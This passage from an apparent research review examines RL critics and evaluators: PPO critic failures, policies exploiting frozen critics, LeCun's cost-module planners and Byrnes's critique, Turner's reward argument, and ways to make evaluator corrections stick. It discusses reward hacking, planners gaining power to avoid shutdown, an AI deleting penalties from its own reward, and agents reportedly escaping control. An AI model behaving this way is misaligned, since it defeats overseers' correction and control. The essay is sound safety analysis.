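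Critics had also performed badly on long reasoning. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) identifies two causes. First, developers often started the critic from a copy of the reward model, which had learned to score finished answers and gave biased predictions for unfinished ones. Second, under PPO's usual setting of λ = 0.95, the weight of the final reward shrinks with each token of distance from the end. At 200 tokens before the end, the weight is about 0.00004, so the policy learns almost entirely from the critic's estimates.

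The paper's remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the critic alone on answers from a fixed policy, using their actual final rewards. It then trains the critic and the policy together, with λ = 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy. *VAPO* (2025) builds on this method and reports that without such measures, PPO's answers became very short and its performance fell.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called DVPO in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*. They train a value model on the preference data, freeze it, and use its scores as the advantages when they train the language model. They argue that training a value model during reinforcement learning adds no information, because it learns only from a fixed reward model, which learned only from the preference data. DVPO matched or beat other methods on chat benchmarks while using 30 to 40 percent less memory and 30 to 45 percent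 less training time.

The correct values change as the policy does, which weakens the argument. Huang and colleagues address this by giving the value model samples of the policy's behavior as an extra input. But their proof that the two approaches are equivalent assumes that the frozen model's values stay accurate, which is the main uncertainty. Freezing also changes what the policy optimizes. Later rewards can correct an ordinary PPO critic's mistakes, but DVPO's value model is itself the objective, so the policy can learn to exploit its errors.

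### When the critic becomes the reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of exploitation in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on mathematics with PPO and a verifier, froze the critic, and continued training with the critic's score as the only reward. The critic scored correct answers from the trained policy higher than incorrect ones in about 96 percent of paired comparisons.

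It was also biased against long answers. Among answers to the same problem that were equally right or wrong, length and score had a correlation of −0.43. A policy trained on the raw score learned to stop reasoning. When the score was corrected for length, the policy briefly outperformed ordinary PPO and then lost its gains.

The version that worked applied the length correction, then converted the score to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The policy could therefore no longer gain by raising an answer's score further above the threshold. This version matched PPO with a verifier without using any correct answers during this stage. The earlier stage had used about 560,000 answers checked by the verifier, so the critic already contained information from those checks.

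It is less certain whether a critic can identify the good and bad steps within an answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that critics distinguish one answer from another but largely miss changes in value within an answer, a problem it calls "value flattening". Li and colleagues' critic partly fits this description. After 256 tokens it could predict success well, but mainly because it recognized which problems were hard. Its comparisons of attempts at the same problem started near chance and improved as more of the reasoning appeared.

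### When is a critic worth its cost?

The latest comparison is Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, which reports more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. It explains the choice with two numbers. One is c, how closely a method's average update points in the right direction, where 1 is perfect. The other is ν, how noisy its updates are. With B answers per update, the expected accuracy of the direction is roughly

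c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 100, because its critic adds some bias but reduces noise, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers per update, PPO's accuracy is 0.64 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000 answers, PPO's accuracy is 0.90 and GRPO's is 0.95, because a larger batch averages out noise but can't remove the critic's bias.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. On short mathematics problems, PPO did better with small batches. GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at about 1,000 answers per update, and matched the version that relied on it least at about 250. For agents doing long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO caught up only at about 2,000 answers per update, the largest batch tested, and Wei and colleagues trained each of those agents only once. After accounting for the extra computation that critics require, they conclude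 that critics are most worthwhile when the training budget is small. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that a method with an improved critic can match or beat a group-based method while using only one answer per prompt.

Critics may therefore return as tasks become longer and each attempt becomes more expensive.

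## Would aligning the evaluator align the system?

Aligning the evaluator would align the system only if the system keeps choosing what the evaluator scores highly and the evaluator is right about the unusual options a capable system can find. A planner keeps following its evaluator, but it searches through options the evaluator may misjudge. A trained policy is less likely to find the evaluator's mistakes, but correcting them may not change how the policy behaves.

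### The argument in premises

The argument for concentrating on the evaluator has three premises:

1. The evaluator scores outcomes correctly, so better outcomes get higher scores.
2. The system chooses what the evaluator scores highly.
3. Both of these stay true in new situations and after further training.

The premises don't have to hold perfectly. Suppose the evaluator's score for every available option is within ε of its true value, and the system's choice scores at most g below the highest-scoring option. Then

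true value of the choice ≥ true value of the best option − 2ε − g

The factor of 2 arises because the evaluator may both overrate the chosen option and underrate the best one. With ε = 0.1 and g = 0.05, the system loses at most 0.25.

Suppose people in the warehouse have started walking in the corridor, so taking it is really worth −1, but the evaluator still scores it 1.0. The robot takes the corridor and does 1.8 worse than it would on the ramp. The whole loss comes from the evaluator's error, since g is zero. An engineer then corrects the score, which reduces ε to zero. If the robot runs on a trained policy, it still takes the corridor and loses 1.8, but now the whole loss is g.

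### LeCun's proposal

In a position paper, Yann LeCun (2022) proposed building AI around an explicit evaluator called a "cost module", which gives lower numbers to better situations. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or a broken rule of behavior. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

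Course slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, summarize how the system plans:

1. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
2. A world model predicts the state that follows each action.
3. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the system adds up the scores.
4. The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total, and the system carries out its first action or first few actions.

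Planning every action is slow, so the design also has a fast mode, in which a policy maps the perceived state directly to an action. LeCun proposes training this policy to reproduce the planner's actions, so that a skill becomes automatic with practice.

LeCun (2024) lists safety "by design, not by fine-tuning" as one goal for such systems. In a 2025 post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, he proposed hard-wiring AI so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. The main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* also gives some of his simpler guardrails, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

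LeCun has recently made similar statements. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences might be dangerous. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped control, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. LeCun called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed containment. On October 12 he told an audience in Seoul that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to the Chinese news site 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

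These statements explain why LeCun prefers planners, but not how to write a cost function for something like empathy. He also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That is close to what worries his critics, who expect trouble from systems that competently pursue an incomplete objective.

### Can a fixed evaluator judge everything a planner might try?

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. If "hunger" means a low battery, a capable planner has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it. Removing these drives would not be enough, because almost any goal gives a planner reasons to keep running and gain resources.

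LeCun's paper also suggests costs that favor human company, praise and joy, and that penalize human pain. Byrnes works through one way to build them, in which people watch video from a robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is feeling joy. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the developers freeze it inside the cost module. If the AI then straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, and they thank it for the drugs, the network might give the scene the highest scores for joy, praise and company, and detect no pain.

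Byrnes identifies two places where the evaluation can fail. The frozen network has to evaluate scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to predict the network's evaluations of plans unlike any the system has tried. The planner makes both problems worse, because a search for low costs tends to find plans whose costs are underestimated. The falling gold scores in the experiments on reward model overoptimization are a small-scale example.

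One commenter on the critique objected that the intrinsic cost would read the world model's internal representation, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the frozen network generalize but would not remove either problem. It could also make the rating harder, since people would have to judge internal states they can't easily interpret. And because the world model keeps learning, the same numbers could change meaning while the intrinsic cost stays the same.

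Another commenter suggested treating "immutable" as "changing very slowly". Developers would revise the intrinsic cost between versions of the system, and would slow the world model's learning enough for people and the other components to keep up. This would also ease a conflict between LeCun's design and the aim of correcting the evaluator. The paper says the intrinsic cost must not be changed by learning or from outside, which protects it from drift and tampering but also rules out a quick correction. The drawback of the commenter's solution is that the system would adapt slowly to new circumstances.

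LeCun's simpler guardrails avoid some of these difficulties, because a rule about knives doesn't require a general definition of human welfare. But the guardrails cover only the dangers designers anticipated, and a planner is useful largely because it finds unexpected plans. Byrnes accepts that a good intrinsic cost probably exists, since people are often kind, but wants researchers to find it before they make such planners powerful.

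Some alignment researchers conclude that nobody should build an AI whose goal is a high score from an evaluator. They compare a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother judging him hard-working, and who therefore gains by fooling her. These researchers would rather train an AI to care about the outcome itself, and to consider a few sensible plans instead of searching all possible plans.

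Critics of this view reply that training can instill the wrong goal just as easily. If developers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for producing them, it may learn to make pictures. They also point out that a flawed evaluator can still be good enough if the planner can't find its flaws.

A system is more likely to find plans that fool the evaluator if it searches more. If one plan in a million fools the evaluator, a system that considers 10 random plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. With a million random plans, the chance is 63 percent. Keeping the search small therefore protects against such plans, but less so if the system has learned to propose plans that score well, because its proposals are then no longer random.

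### A correct score for a wrong prediction

A planner scores the outcomes it predicts, which may not be the ones that occur. If the world model wrongly predicts an empty corridor, even a perfectly designed penalty for hitting people will not affect the plan. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns against inferring safety from accurate predictions alone. Errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the system updates.

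*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested whether predictions of consequences make language model agents safer. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Using them to constrain the agents' actions could help, but the benefit varied between models and environments. The constraints also made the agents much more expensive to run and sometimes less likely to complete the task. The agents were language models with a predictor added, so the results are weak evidence about systems designed around a world model from the start. They are still evidence against assuming that any look-ahead makes an agent safer.

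### Does training give a policy the evaluator's goal?

The premise that the system chooses what the evaluator scores highly faces a different objection when the policy is trained. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal. Suppose developers reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it, and these need not involve any thought of reward. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers reward directly, its training has given it no particular reason to press the button.

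Turner argues that training on reward favors policies that pursue any reliable correlate of reward just as strongly as policies that seek reward itself. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object, for example, training also favors policies that head for red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people have that as their main aim. Turner therefore advises developers to stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and instead ask what kinds of thinking each reward reinforces.

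Turner later clarified that his essay is about model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Planners are the clearest case, since they explicitly compare actions by predicted reward. Language models are harder to classify because their pretraining data includes text about reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner says his essay does not analyze the effects of such pretraining.

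In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes (2026) replies that an AI can fail to maximize its reward and still be indifferent to people. Byrnes expects an AI that is rewarded whenever its supervisor smiles to end up wanting smiles rather than wanting to be kind, partly because smiles are easier to recognize than kindness and come closer in time to the reward. Turner's argument shows that a good evaluator might not produce a good policy, but it gives no reason to expect one from a bad evaluator.

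A learned critic can also omit part of a correct reward function. Byrnes notes that in most planning systems that learn from reward, a penalty that has never applied has no effect on what the system currently favors. A sufficiently capable system might then delete the penalty from its own reward function, because its forecasts include no reason not to. LeCun's design is partly protected, since its planner applies the intrinsic cost directly to predicted states. Such a penalty would still count if the harm fell within the planned sequence, but the critic could fail to account for harm that came later.

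A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 critique added two more ways training could fail. The critic may never learn to estimate future rewards well, and the actor may learn to maximize something other than the critic's score. The CoinRun agent, which ran past the point its critic scored highest, could be an example of the second failure. Byrnes thinks the main danger is a system whose actor, critic and world model all work as intended but together produce a harmful plan. Better training could fix the commenter's two failures, but it would make this kind of system more likely.

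### Are trained policies safer than planners?

Some alignment researchers expect the answer to depend on how a system optimizes. Given enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find plans unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on the function it maximizes. An amortized optimizer mostly repeats and extends the behavior in its training data, so developers can influence it through the data as well as the reward. Extra computing power should mainly help it fit the data more closely, which makes a sudden change in behavior less likely. On this view, trained policies are probably safer, although the most capable systems are likely to combine the two approaches.

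One objection is that a reinforcement learning system produces its own data. Developers can spend extra computing power on exploration, and if the system finds a way to exploit its evaluator, the policy learns that behavior from the data. Another objection is that a policy may learn to search internally, as the Sokoban network does to some extent. Staying close to training behavior also doesn't always help. The CoinRun agent failed because it kept doing what it had done in training.

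The argument is most convincing for a policy trained to imitate a fixed set of human examples, which people can inspect before training. It is weaker for a policy trained against an evaluator over millions of attempts.

### What practice does to the link

The outcome devaluation experiments described earlier tested an animal parallel to the premise that the system will keep following its evaluator after further training. Rats trained with 100 rewarded presses mostly stopped working for a food they no longer wanted, while those trained with 500 kept working for it.

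Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explained this with a model in which the brain has both a planner and a store of learned action values. Each includes an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the more certain one controls behavior. The planner makes better use of limited experience, so it controls behavior at first. The stored values become more certain with practice, while the planner's estimates always contain some error from the shortcuts needed to look ahead. Eventually the stored values take over, and they do not change when the food loses its appeal.

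The model also accounts for some exceptions. Even after long training, rats remain sensitive to devaluation in actions that come just before eating, which require little planning. They also remain sensitive in tasks where two actions lead to two different foods, because the stored values then take more learning.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits Without Values*, proposed that habits involve no values at all. In their model, each action in a given situation has a habit strength H, which changes every time the animal acts:

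- H increases by α(1 − H) if the animal takes the action.
- H decreases by αH if it does something else.

Reward matters only because it leads the animal to repeat some actions more than others. If α is 0.01 and H starts at zero, H reaches 0.63 after 100 repetitions and 0.99 after 500.

The two accounts of habit imply different ways to change one. If a habit consists of stored values, revising those values changes behavior, but if it consists only of repetition, there are no values to revise and the animal has to practice doing something else. A Q-learning system is like the first case, and a policy trained by behavioral cloning is like the second. LeCun's fast mode also seems closer to the second, because its policy learns from the planner's actions. A new intrinsic cost would change that policy only after the planner began to act differently and the policy trained on the new actions.

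We can't infer from rats how quickly a machine will form habits, and a machine's designer can decide when its planner runs. Still, the model of Daw and colleagues suggests that the designer should not give the policy control whenever it is confident. The policy would be most confident in the most practiced situations, and correcting the evaluator would not lower that confidence. It would be safer to return control to the planner after every correction until the policy has been retrained.

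### Three ways to make a correction take effect

| Design | What correcting the evaluator achieves | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search before every decision | The next decision can change | Computing time for each decision | The search finds options that the evaluator overrates |
| Retrain the policy after each correction | Behavior changes once training ends | New training and testing | Old behavior survives in situations that training missed |
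| Use disagreement between policy and evaluator as a warning | The system flags actions that now score badly | Extra scoring and false alarms | Nothing happens when both make the same mistake |

**Searching before every decision** gives the fastest correction, though not always a complete one. In the earlier AlphaZero-style example, the robot took the ramp 94 percent of the time after a long search but only 45 percent after a short one, because the old policy still guided the search. A learned critic delays the correction further. Suppose LeCun's planner looks 10 steps ahead and an engineer raises the intrinsic cost of a collision that would come at step 12. The critic estimates all costs beyond step 10, so the planner will use the old collision cost until the critic learns the new one. Search can also take a lot of computation. In the experiments that reused PPO's critic to guide a language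 model, it made writing up to about 100 times slower.

An intermediate option is a policy that takes the critic's gradient as an input. Marino and colleagues connected such a policy to a new value estimator without retraining.

**Retraining after each correction** keeps the finished system fast. It is also necessary for a policy that runs alone, because an agent whose training has ended still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback, as *Two notions of a goal* points out. However, it is hard to know when the retraining has worked. Developers can force the policy to try actions that it now rarely takes, or have a planner supply new examples. Even then, the policy may keep its old goal in situations that the new training didn't include, much as Brown and Young's agents stayed attracted to the first object they had learned to find. Tests after retraining should therefore include situations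 that the training left out.

**Using disagreement as a warning** lets the policy act at nearly full speed while the evaluator checks its choices. For each decision, the system computes

highest score among the alternatives − score of the policy's choice

and stops if the difference exceeds a threshold. After the corridor correction, the difference is 1.8, so the robot would stop at the junction instead of driving into people. It still needs something else to choose the ramp, such as a planner or a human operator.

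False alarms may be the largest practical drawback. Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 is harmful, and the check catches 90 percent of harmful decisions but also stops 2 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 decisions, it would stop 90 harmful actions and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 4 percent of the alarms would be real. Some disagreements are also legitimate. For example, the robot that checks whether the corridor is clear would set off an alarm on every trip if the evaluator already knew whether it was clear.

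The evaluator's check on the policy is least useful when both learned from the same data, since they are then likely to share mistakes. A policy trained to exploit the evaluator is an extreme case, because its worst actions are the ones the evaluator scores highest. Developers could reduce this risk with a second evaluator that is trained on different data and never used to train the policy.

A robot could also combine these designs by running its policy on routine trips, switching to a planner when the difference in scores is large, and saving those cases for the next round of retraining. After a correction, it would plan every trip until the retrained policy had passed its tests. This limits the computationally intensive search to the situations that need it most, but a mistake shared by the policy and the evaluator would still go unnoticed on routine trips.
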